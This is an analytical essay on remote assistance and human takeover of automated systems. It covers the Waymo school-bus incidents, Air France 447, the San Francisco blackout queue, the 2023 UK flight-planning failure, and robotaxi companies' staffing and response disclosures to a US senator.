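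Some news coverage claims more than this evidence supports. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask its question. The NTSB gives only the order of these events, which does not show that one caused the other. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presents a cause as settled, but the NTSB has not determined one.

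In September 2026, the NTSB's published account of the Austin case was still preliminary. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page had listed the case as ongoing in June. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also warned against guessing at the causes before then.

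The question, whose wording is public, is flawed because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was another kind of bus, that its lights were off, or that the assistant couldn't see any lights. Only the first two would justify driving on. Separate questions, with "I can't tell" as a possible answer, would have distinguished these three cases.

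The preliminary account does not describe what the assistant could see. The stop arms may have been outside the picture, or the flashing lights may have been dark when the assistant looked. Seeing other drivers pass the bus may also have led the assistant to think that nobody needed to stop. To test these conjectures, investigators would need a recording of the assistant's screen, and they would need to know how long the assistant looked at it and what other answers it offered.

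It is also unclear why the car accepted the answer, since Waymo says its cars can reject one. The car had stopped before asking, so it presumably had some evidence that stopping was right. A simple calculation shows why that evidence should still count after the assistant replies. Suppose the car's sensors make it 90 per cent likely that the bus is loading, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is

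**(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16 per cent.**

If the sensors had put the chance at 50 per cent, the same answer would reduce it to 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that a reliable assistant's answer can still leave a serious risk when it contradicts strong evidence from the car. Waiting a few seconds for a second look would do little harm by comparison.

Waymo cars had also been passing school buses before this assistant answered the question. Shepardson reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars to update their software, and said a software problem had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that they would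 obey the law, but Waymo refused. Staying away would have been a modest form of degraded service, and no assistant would have had to answer the question on those streets at those times.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the automation had detected | What the person received | What the person could do | Conclusion so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Conflicting airspeeds | An alarm and a list of consequences, but no cause | Hold a steady pitch and thrust; once stalled, lower the nose | Gaps in training, unclear displays, failed teamwork |
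| Tempe | An object, 5.6 seconds before impact | An alert with 0.2 seconds left | Brake, if already watching the road | A distracted driver and poor company oversight |
| San Francisco | A collision, wrongly classified | No request to approve the movement | Nothing before the car moved off | Cruise's recall notice attributes the movement to the software |
| Austin | A possible school bus | A yes-or-no question; the picture is not public | Answer "Yes" and keep the car stopped | None; the investigation is open |

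More time would have helped in Tempe, but time was not the main problem in Austin. The crew over the Atlantic had more than four minutes before impact, but they needed to understand the situation within the first minute. If a company responded to all four cases by lengthening its warnings, it would not fix the ambiguous question or the missing diagnosis.

### Thirteen crews that kept control

The BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had unreliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits of speed and attitude. Apart from five deliberate descents, one of 3,500 feet, crews generally kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. The pilots gave priority to flying the aircraft and either held a normal cruising attitude or descended to gain a margin of safety. On one flight, the displayed speed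 was invalid for a continuous 3 minutes and 20 seconds, more than three times as long as any speed display was wrong on Flight 447.

These takeovers succeeded, although the BEA found no sign that any of the crews had used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Four crews did not identify the problem. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and almost all the crews who heard it in these and similar events found it surprising and irrelevant.

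Flight 447's crew skipped the procedure and gave little weight to the first stall warnings, but so did crews who landed safely. Those omissions therefore can't explain the crash by themselves. The more important difference seems to be that Flight 447's pilot raised the nose sharply and kept it up.

A 2003 flight also supports that view. Both pilots of an A330 belonging to the Brazilian airline TAM pulled the nose up after their autopilot disconnected, one of them moving the control as far as it would go. The aircraft reached 13 degrees nose-up and the stall warning sounded several times, and the pilots responded by pushing the nose down hard. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA left this flight out of the 13 because it had no report from the crew, so the group omits the known case most like the start of the accident.

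Because the aircraft in earlier incidents had not strayed far from their paths, nobody acted on the fact that crews weren't using the procedure meant to protect them. Air France pilots reported nine such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009. The airline interviewed most of the pilots who had reported them and decided in autumn 2008 that there was no immediate threat to safety. The airline and Airbus concentrated on finding better probes, and the first batch arrived six days before the crash.

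After the accident, Air France searched its recorded flight data and found six more incidents for which no pilot had filed a safety report. If they happened in the same period as the nine reported incidents, pilots had left 40 per cent of the total unreported. Pilots may be less likely to file a safety report about a failure they handled easily, so successful takeovers are probably the most under-reported.

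A success rate cannot be calculated from cases selected this way, because the accidents include only failed takeovers and the BEA's 13 flights include only successful ones. Even if those flights were a random sample, they would not prove much, because 13 successes in a row would still occur about 5 per cent of the time if one takeover in five failed.

How incidents are detected also affects which places seem dangerous. Koopman points out that most of the school-bus reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras to catch drivers who pass them illegally. Reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see a robotaxi pass a bus illegally. Austin's higher count may therefore reflect better detection as well as more violations.

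Hindsight can also make a crew's mistakes harder to understand. Anyone who reads about Flight 447 knows from the start that the aircraft is about to stall, and may find it hard to believe that three pilots missed it. Comparing the crew with others in a similar position is a useful check, and it led the BEA to treat their initial surprise and distrust of the warning as normal. The BEA was less sure why the pilot kept the nose up. It suggested several possible reasons, including shock, attention fixed on the roll, and his earlier wish to climb above the cloud, but had no way to choose between them.

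The investigation was harder because the flight recorder had not stored the readings on the right-hand displays, in front of the pilot who was flying. Investigators had to calculate much of what he probably saw, and the BEA repeated an old recommendation to install cameras that record the instrument panel. The same gap could occur in remote assistance if a company keeps the assistant's answer but not the picture that led to it. The company should save the picture even when the answer was right, because those records would show whether other assistants had succeeded with the same view or had been luckier.

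## When a whole service fails at once

Each of those accidents involved a single vehicle. The people dealing with it may have lacked information or practice, but dozens of other vehicles weren't failing at the same time. In Austin, a police officer with Waymo's help took less than two minutes to move a car that was blocking an ambulance. In San Francisco ten weeks earlier, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City staff could call Waymo there too, but a power cut had left many other cars waiting for help.

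### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

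In early January, Waymo's representative declined to give the state regulator a timeline or the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave a count of stops and an outline of events in a formal filing. The city's transport agency responded with its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines the two filings.

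| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking the road |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo on the way |
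| 17:28 | City staff first call Waymo's emergency hotline about the ambulance |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher calling about a blocked fire crew is still on hold after at least eight minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem robotaxis than at any other time that day |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours, which may be why nobody stopped the service sooner. But firefighters had moved a car by mid-afternoon, and dispatchers started calling the hotline at around three. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

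Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 Waymo cars drove there during those hours, an average of just under two stops per car, so some news reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops were in ordinary traffic jams and had nothing to do with dark signals.

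The count is a poor measure of the harm, since a two-minute stop in a side street counts the same as a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. The city's records are also incomplete, because its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. The records list 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

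### Why the queue grew

A small team can support a large fleet as long as the cars' problems are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour. The demand figures in this example are invented. If the requests are independent, the hourly total will rarely differ from 500 by more than about 70. Five agents who each take 30 seconds per request could answer 600 an hour and would almost never fall far behind.

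In a common-cause failure, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. If the traffic lights go out, and each car meets 15 dark signals an hour and asks for confirmation at half of them, a fleet of 1,000 cars would send 7,500 requests an hour. Waymo had 70 agents on duty in February 2026. At 30 seconds per request, that many agents could answer 8,400 an hour, just enough to keep up.

Now suppose that each answer takes 60 seconds, perhaps because the junctions are crowded and harder to judge. The agents can answer only 4,200 requests an hour, and the backlog at first grows by 3,300 an hour. It can't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach any new signals and sends no new requests. The backlog stops growing when the cars that are still moving send only as many requests as the agents can answer:

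**moving cars × 7.5 requests an hour = 4,200, so 560 cars are moving.**

The other 440 are standing at junctions, and each stop lasts a little over six minutes. About 370 cars would have stopped within a quarter of an hour and 430 within half an hour. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after requests surged. In this example, the queue would have reached its full size by then. The backlog would level off because 44 per cent of the fleet had stopped, but a manager who looked only at the backlog might think the worst was over.

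The next table compares ways of shortening the queue, assuming that requests arrive evenly and that each car drives on as soon as it gets an answer.

| Change | Answers an hour | Cars stopped | Cars moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (70 agents, 60 seconds an answer) | 4,200 | 440 | 560 |
| Add 30 agents | 6,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Get answers back to 30 seconds | 8,400 | About 60 | About 940 |
| Have cars ask at a quarter of dark signals | 4,200 | About 60 | About 940 |
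| Take 400 cars off the road | 4,200 | About 70 | About 530 |

Taking 400 cars off the road leaves almost as many cars moving as before. It mostly shrinks the queue, leaving about 370 fewer cars blocking junctions. A company that delays reducing its service to avoid letting passengers down may therefore gain very little.

Delays on real streets can be worse than in this example, because a car can get its answer and still be stuck behind another car. A Stanford CIS commentary on the blackout notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to do if the company, including its remote assistants, treats each car as independent. An assistant who takes requests in order of arrival cannot know that the thirtieth car in the queue is blocking a fire engine.

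When a whole fleet fails, somebody needs to know how far the power cut extends, which stopped cars are blocking others and which streets the emergency services need. No single car's cameras can supply this information. That person also needs the authority to change the order of the queue or stop sending cars out.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. It has since added a way to mark part of a city as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. In the example, the marker would have much the same effect as having cars ask at fewer signals, and the alert would let managers act before the queue peaked.

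Asking less often has a drawback, because the cars send these requests when they are uncertain. With the marker in place, more cars will cross dark junctions without a person checking the decision. That is reasonable if assistants nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, but Waymo has not published how often they disagreed.

Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption when city supervisors questioned them at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, they also described more training for hotline staff and a new system for dealing with the most serious problems first. They declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when Waymo would have more capacity to respond. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that Waymo's incident-response manager could not say how many extra staff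 the company had hired for surges. He also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages into the cars' software, which the fire and emergency management departments had asked for.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood was incredulous that the city might depend on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo's product director replied that their location had made no difference in December. He was probably right about the speed of the answers, since a link abroad adds a fraction of a second and the queue added minutes. A phone network failure could cut off assistants abroad, but it could cut off assistants in the next street just as easily. Supervisor Myrna Melgar made the broader criticism that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

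Events before and after the blackout support her view to some extent. SFMTA reports that in June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 several Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic until their batteries died, and tow trucks had to remove them. Knowing which districts had lost power would not have helped those cars. A company that prepares only for the cause of its last widespread failure may be just as short of staff when the next one has a different cause.

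### Britain's flight-planning failure

British air traffic staff faced a service-wide failure on 28 August 2023, but they had more time and an established way to reduce traffic. The failed system was conventional software that processes flight plans and passes the details to controllers. NERL, which provides most of the country's air traffic control, operates it. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a valid plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

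The plan included the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. DVL is also the code for Deauville in France, which was later on the route. The software confused the two while searching for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, and produced a route with the exit point before the entry point. The program then shut itself down to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup had its own power supply and room but ran the same software, so when it took over and received the same plan, it shut down as well. All of this happened within about 20 seconds.

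Staff began entering flight plans by hand straight away.

| Local time | Time since failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | Both systems stop |
| 09:06 | 0:34 | The on-site engineer has tried a restart; staff contact a system specialist at home |
| 11:00 | 2:28 | A limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:30 | 3:58 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
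| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | Engineers hold their first call with the software's manufacturer |
| 13:00 | 4:28 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | The last restrictions end |

Controllers could keep working because another computer already held flight data for the next four hours. But flights change their speed, route or height, and somebody has to update the record. NERL estimates that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand, however much data was stored.

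The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry. Staff could process about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour, so they concentrated on aircraft that were already flying. NERL and Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, reduced departures to what the staff could handle. Staff also picked out flights, especially urgent ones, that could safely leave without a slot. Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure.

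Holding flights on the ground reduces the work that reaches controllers, because an aircraft that hasn't taken off needs nothing from them. In the staffing example, taking 400 cars off the road reduces work in the same way. British staff also had an agreed procedure for holding flights, and Eurocontrol issued the restrictions two minutes after NERL's first formal call. Waymo could have reduced its service too, but it kept taking passengers for nearly an hour after requests surged.

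### Getting the right engineer

Finding the fault took longer than it should have, partly because it was a public holiday and the specialist was on call at home. After trying to fix the system remotely, the specialist needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. But a restart couldn't have solved the problem, because the faulty plan was still at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again.

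NERL's engineers knew both the queue and the processing system, but the manufacturer's engineers knew more about the connection between them. The manufacturer's engineers estimated that they found the solution within 30 minutes of hearing about the problem. Automatic processing returned 1 hour and 48 minutes after the first call with them. If NERL had called at 09:06 and the work had gone equally quickly, the system would have been running by 10:54, just before the first restrictions. That is probably too optimistic, because NERL's earlier tests helped the manufacturer rule out several causes. Still, calling the manufacturer earlier would probably have saved more time than getting the specialist to the site faster.

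The review also found that no single manager was in charge of the whole incident, and that NERL had no clear documents showing how its systems connected. More staff might not have solved either problem. NERL calculated that keeping a specialist on site at all times would require 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The review panel thought this might not be justified all year but saw a case for it in the busy summer months.

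The panel also considered whether people could replace the failed system. NERL estimated that about 200 extra staff, costing £10.75 million a year, could provide 80 per cent of the system's capacity by hand during the seven busiest months. The panel agreed that this wasn't worthwhile. The failure probably cost airlines, passengers and others £75 million to £100 million, enough to pay the extra staff for seven to nine years, so the financial argument is more finely balanced than it looks. NERL's safety argument is stronger, because so much manual entry would introduce more errors.

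Staff may not have known how the system would handle a plan like this one. In tests in June 2024, NERL found that the original 2018 version would have passed the plan to a person and continued processing the others. The manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021 and left out the check that made this possible. An update can therefore remove a safe way of failing from conventional software as well as from a learned system, and nobody may notice until an unusual case arrives.

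Airlines complained that they learned of the problem too late to prepare. NERL held its first conference call with them more than three hours after the failure, and a group of regional airports heard about the failure from the BBC. NERL worried that early warnings of faults it might quickly fix would cause needless disruption. The airlines said they would rather have had the warning, which seems reasonable because an airline can start looking for spare crews and hotel rooms without cancelling anything.

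### Withdrawing a service

Waymo left no cars stranded when it suspended freeway rides in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars drove into an active freeway construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past the Highway Patrol. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems.

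Adding remote assistants would do little about silent failures like these, because the cars may not ask for help. Keeping the cars off freeways avoids the situation. Waymo has kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, which again makes a person on board responsible for taking over, but it does not use its driverless cars for these tests in California.

WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, and that Koopman expected their loss to hurt its airport business most. Passengers can still reach San Francisco airport on local roads, but the trip takes longer.

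Withdrawing a service gives a company time to fix a fault but doesn't show when the fault is gone. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway service in May, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. Waymo recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. The November incidents suggest that the fixes were incomplete, or that the tests before the return didn't cover enough kinds of roadworks.

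### Who carries the passengers

After a withdrawal, passengers need another way to travel, but the failure may have disrupted that as well. In San Francisco, stopped Waymo cars blocked the city's Muni transit vehicles in at least seven incidents and delayed one vehicle by 41 minutes. Even an empty car can hold up a full bus, so a failure can affect more people than the robotaxi passengers it strands.

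Passengers already in the cars had to decide whether to stay. Waymo tells riders to remain seated with their seatbelts on if a trip can't continue, but lets them use their own judgement about leaving. Transport Topics (2025) describes a passenger who spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support from a stopped car, then got out and walked the last couple of blocks home. Customer support, remote assistance and the emergency hotline were all overloaded at the same time. Moving staff between these jobs would have helped only if they were trained for both.

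The British failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. Airlines with spare aircraft and crews recovered sooner. NERL ended its conference calls once the system was working again, although the airlines still had aircraft and crews in the wrong places. Restoring the service took more work after the automation was fixed, and people who had never operated the failed system had to do much of it.

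### Who moves the cars

Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 cases in which its own roadside staff or tow trucks manually retrieved a car, and two in which emergency crews moved one. The city documented at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved automated vehicles, and thinks the true number is much higher. Waymo may not know about every car that firefighters move, which could explain the difference.

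According to San Francisco's fire department, a firefighter first tries to direct the car with hand signals. If that doesn't work, the firefighter speaks to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If a remote worker can't move the car either, the company may release it for the firefighter to drive. Every step takes a trained person away from the emergency, and every step after the hand signals depends on reaching someone at the company.

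Emergency crews are a poor reserve during a blackout because it also increases their own work. The fire department received 801 calls, including some about people stuck in lifts, in the 24 hours from 8 am on the day of the blackout, compared with a daily average of 507. The city's 911 centre took about 40 per cent more calls than usual. Its dispatchers still had to make 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes, mostly spent on hold. The longest call took 53 minutes.

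A plan that relies on firefighters to clear stranded cars therefore gives them two jobs at once. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. This training will make some takeovers quicker, but a trained firefighter still has to wait if the company must release the car and nobody there answers.

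## What working operations show

Few outsiders knew much about the job done by the remote staff whose queue grew during the San Francisco blackout. The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* describes a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 at which Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Waymo's chief safety officer where the company's remote assistants worked. The officer said some were in the Philippines, but he had no precise figures.

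The day before, Markey had sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies that run automated vehicles. Their replies, dated between 17 February and 26 March, describe the work in some detail, but the companies chose which questions to answer. Policy or legal staff signed six of the seven letters, and no letter quotes a remote assistant.

### What remote staff see and may decide

Remote support work is mostly responding to requests from vehicles. Aurora runs driverless lorries, and its specialists give a lorry information or advice when it meets a situation such as an unusual road closure. They can't steer, brake or accelerate the lorry. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the specialists with the dispatchers who advise human drivers.

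When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends an agent the context and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blockage. May Mobility's agents also approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's assistants handle tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and each request goes only to someone certified for that type of task. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

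The companies say less about what staff see on their screens. Zoox shows its staff the sights and sounds the car's sensors pick up and what the car plans to do, which covers the present state and the current plan from the handover list. Motional's agents can use the outside cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. No company mentions showing staff what happened in the seconds before the request, or which sensor readings are uncertain. Without this information, staff may find it easiest to approve the car's plan, because they have little to check it against.

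### Moving a vehicle from a distance

Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can make the car creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. The first agent to do so may have to rely on training alone while traffic approaches, so Waymo's six-monthly retraining probably matters more for this task than for everyday ones.

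Tesla's remote operators can do more. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and change its destination. If everything else fails and the car is stationary, they can drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this avoids waiting for emergency crews or its own field staff to recover the car.

By October 2026, Tesla had reported five collisions after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek. One car went over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and another hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. The others hit a parked SUV, a dumpster and a tree stump. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that the cars that hit the fence and the construction barrier had a safety monitor on board and no passengers.

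All five cars hit stationary objects. The operators may have had trouble judging gaps and distances on a screen, as trainee remote train drivers did, but these accounts don't establish a cause. Tesla uses remote driving only when a car is already stuck, often in a tight space, so it would be unfair to compare these crashes with ordinary driving. Tesla also doesn't disclose how often its operators drive, so outsiders can't calculate whether five collisions is a high or low rate.

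Markey had asked the companies about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter, although two of the crashes had already happened. Waymo called the information confidential. Five weeks earlier, one of its cars had passed a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss. The letters do not disclose the fence and barrier crashes or the school bus incident.

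### When nobody answers

Only Aurora directly explains what its vehicles do if a specialist doesn't respond. The truck should stay safe whatever the reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox say their cars stop or pull over by themselves if the connection fails. May Mobility and Tesla describe neither case, though May Mobility blocks expired commands, which should prevent a car from acting on advice that arrives too late.

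A car that handles a lost connection well may still handle an unanswered request badly. It can detect a dead link quickly, but a car waiting in a long queue has a working link and no staff member free to answer, as happened to Waymo during the blackout. Zoox is the only company that says it would reduce the number of robotaxis in service if its staff became too busy. It tracks their workload in real time and can also call in more people or transfer cases to another centre.

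The investigation report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that a car designed to pull over when it loses contact must rely on remote staff. The companies say their vehicles can drive safely without remote staff. Both claims can be true, because a car that has stopped safely still needs someone to get it moving again. When Motional's agents can't solve a problem, the car stays where it is, and the company may send a person to it.

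### Staffing, hours and training

The table summarises the letters. The link delays for Motional, Nuro and Zoox, and May Mobility's worst case, come from later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | Staff and location | Qualifications and training | Shifts and fatigue controls | One-way link delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pittsburgh; number not given | US licence and five years' driving history; coursework, shadowing and assessment | 12 hours, day or night; fatigue training, reporting and time off | Not given |
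| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" in Michigan | US licence and remote-operations experience; simulation, then supervised work with live vehicles | 8¼ hours; a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked; fitness check before each shift | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas; number not given | US licence, with a few exceptions for disability; about 60 days' training | Not given | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
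| Nuro | United States; number not given | US licence and clean record; a qualification programme | Hours not given; fatigue programme | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto; number not given | US licence held for three years; classroom, driving and simulated cases | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row; software detects inattention | Not given |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty, half in the US and half in the Philippines | US or Philippine licence; a certificate for each task; retraining every six months | About 9 hours; staff can log out to rest | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
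| Zoox | Several US centres; number not given | Driving licence; extra training when tools or the service area change | Hours not given; regular breaks | 333 ms at worst |

Only Waymo gave a staffing figure, about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles in February, and the ratio may have changed since. Its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week at the time, and the company claims more than 270 million driverless miles through July, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

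Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, longer than May Mobility's, but they alternate between three and four shifts a week, so they average 42 hours, only a little more than a usual full-time job. The concern is how well someone responds in the eleventh hour of a night shift, perhaps after a long time with nothing to do. Aurora could check this by comparing errors and response times early and late in the shift, but none of the seven companies published such a comparison.

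Fatigue controls also depend on staff reporting that they are tired. Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue, and May Mobility says that removing a tired agent from duty is not a disciplinary measure. Tesla's operators can stop working if they report fatigue, but the company also says that drowsiness leads to immediate removal and possibly dismissal, so an operator who isn't sure which rule applies has a reason not to report it.

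Companies treat mistakes differently too. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately and requires retraining. Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures. May Mobility turns poorly handled cases into training simulations, coaches the agent, and dismisses people whose errors are serious or persistent. Practising on real cases that colleagues got wrong seems an excellent idea, although it can't prepare anyone for a case that has never occurred. Immediate decertification keeps a struggling agent away from live vehicles but might discourage people from reporting errors that nobody else noticed.

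Markey's office criticises Waymo for using assistants who don't have American driving licences. A licence is a sensible minimum, since it shows that someone has learned the rules of the road. But requiring one may not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because the assistant who gave it was in Michigan and probably had a licence. Waymo also trains its staff in the Philippines on local American road rules. A better check would be to test every assistant, wherever they work, on the situations they help vehicles with.

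### Link delay and response time

Markey asked companies how long a person takes to start handling a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to act after the person intervenes. Most of the companies that gave a figure gave only the network delay, which is much shorter. Waymo said the full interval from request to answer averages "a matter of seconds". No company gave a worst case for this interval, which would show what happens when requests surge.

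During the blackout, cars waited far longer for a free assistant than for the signal to travel, though Markey's office treats the extra signal delay from using assistants abroad as a serious risk.

The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The figure therefore applies mainly to Tesla, which didn't disclose its delay. If sending pictures and commands took half a second in total, a car at 10 mph would travel about 2.2 metres before it responded to what the operator saw, and the operator's reaction time would add to that distance. At 1 mph, the speed at which a remotely driven Tesla hit the dumpster, the car would travel about 22 centimetres during the same delay, which is still a lot in a narrow alley.

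### How often staff step in

None of the seven companies disclosed how often their staff intervene. Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

The companies have some reasonable arguments for not publishing a single figure for requests for help. May Mobility says that nobody has standardised the measure, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed confidently, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A cautious car could therefore look worse than a less cautious one that never requests help. But the companies could avoid this problem by counting types of request separately, such as those that left a car standing in traffic and those in which the answer changed the car's plan.

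Percentages without totals don't show how often cars need remote help. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This shows that its cars have improved at handling such obstacles relative to other problems, but they may not need help less often overall. The 6 per cent could be 6 interactions out of 100 or 600 out of 10,000.

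Waymo's figures at least put an upper limit on how much help agents can give per trip. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid trips a week. That leaves an average of at most 106 seconds of an agent's time per trip, even with no pauses between requests. If each answer took 30 seconds, agents could give at most three or four answers per trip on average. The true number could be a tiny fraction of this, and it would not include requests that the cars resolved themselves.

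Assistants also lose practice at any type of request that becomes rare as the cars improve. Knowing how often each assistant handles each type would help a company decide what to rehearse.

### Whether the car can reject bad advice

The companies' main defence is that the vehicle stays in control and need not follow an operator's advice. Waymo, May Mobility, Motional and Zoox say plainly that their systems can decline a suggestion. Nuro says its system will override dangerous input, and Aurora says its truck acts on advice only when it can do so safely. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey attributes the same assurance to all seven companies, but Tesla does not plainly give it in its letter. Tesla describes limits on speed and acceleration, and checks of the connection and the car's condition, none of which assesses whether the operator is right.

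The claim that the car can reject bad advice is most convincing when the advice is about where to drive. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist, and the car can wait. Waymo says it tests with every software release that its system rejects unsafe paths. The claim is less convincing when the car requests help interpreting something, such as whether a bus's signals are active. It requests help because its software is uncertain, so it may have little basis for rejecting a confident answer. In Austin, the car acted on an assistant's wrong answer.

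Testing the claim would require the number of wrong answers and the share of those that the car rejected. An overall rejection rate wouldn't be enough. Suppose assistants give 100,000 answers a week, 500 of them wrong, and the car rejects 2,000. The rejected answers could include 450 of the wrong ones, which would be a good safeguard, or none, which would mean the car had rejected only correct answers.

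A company could estimate the number of wrong answers by having a second person review a random sample without seeing the first answer. The sample would have to be large, because even if reviewers checked 3,000 answers and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95 per cent confidence), or 100 wrong answers a week in this example. Engineers could also feed deliberately wrong answers to the system in simulation, including some about signals and signs, and publish how many it rejected.

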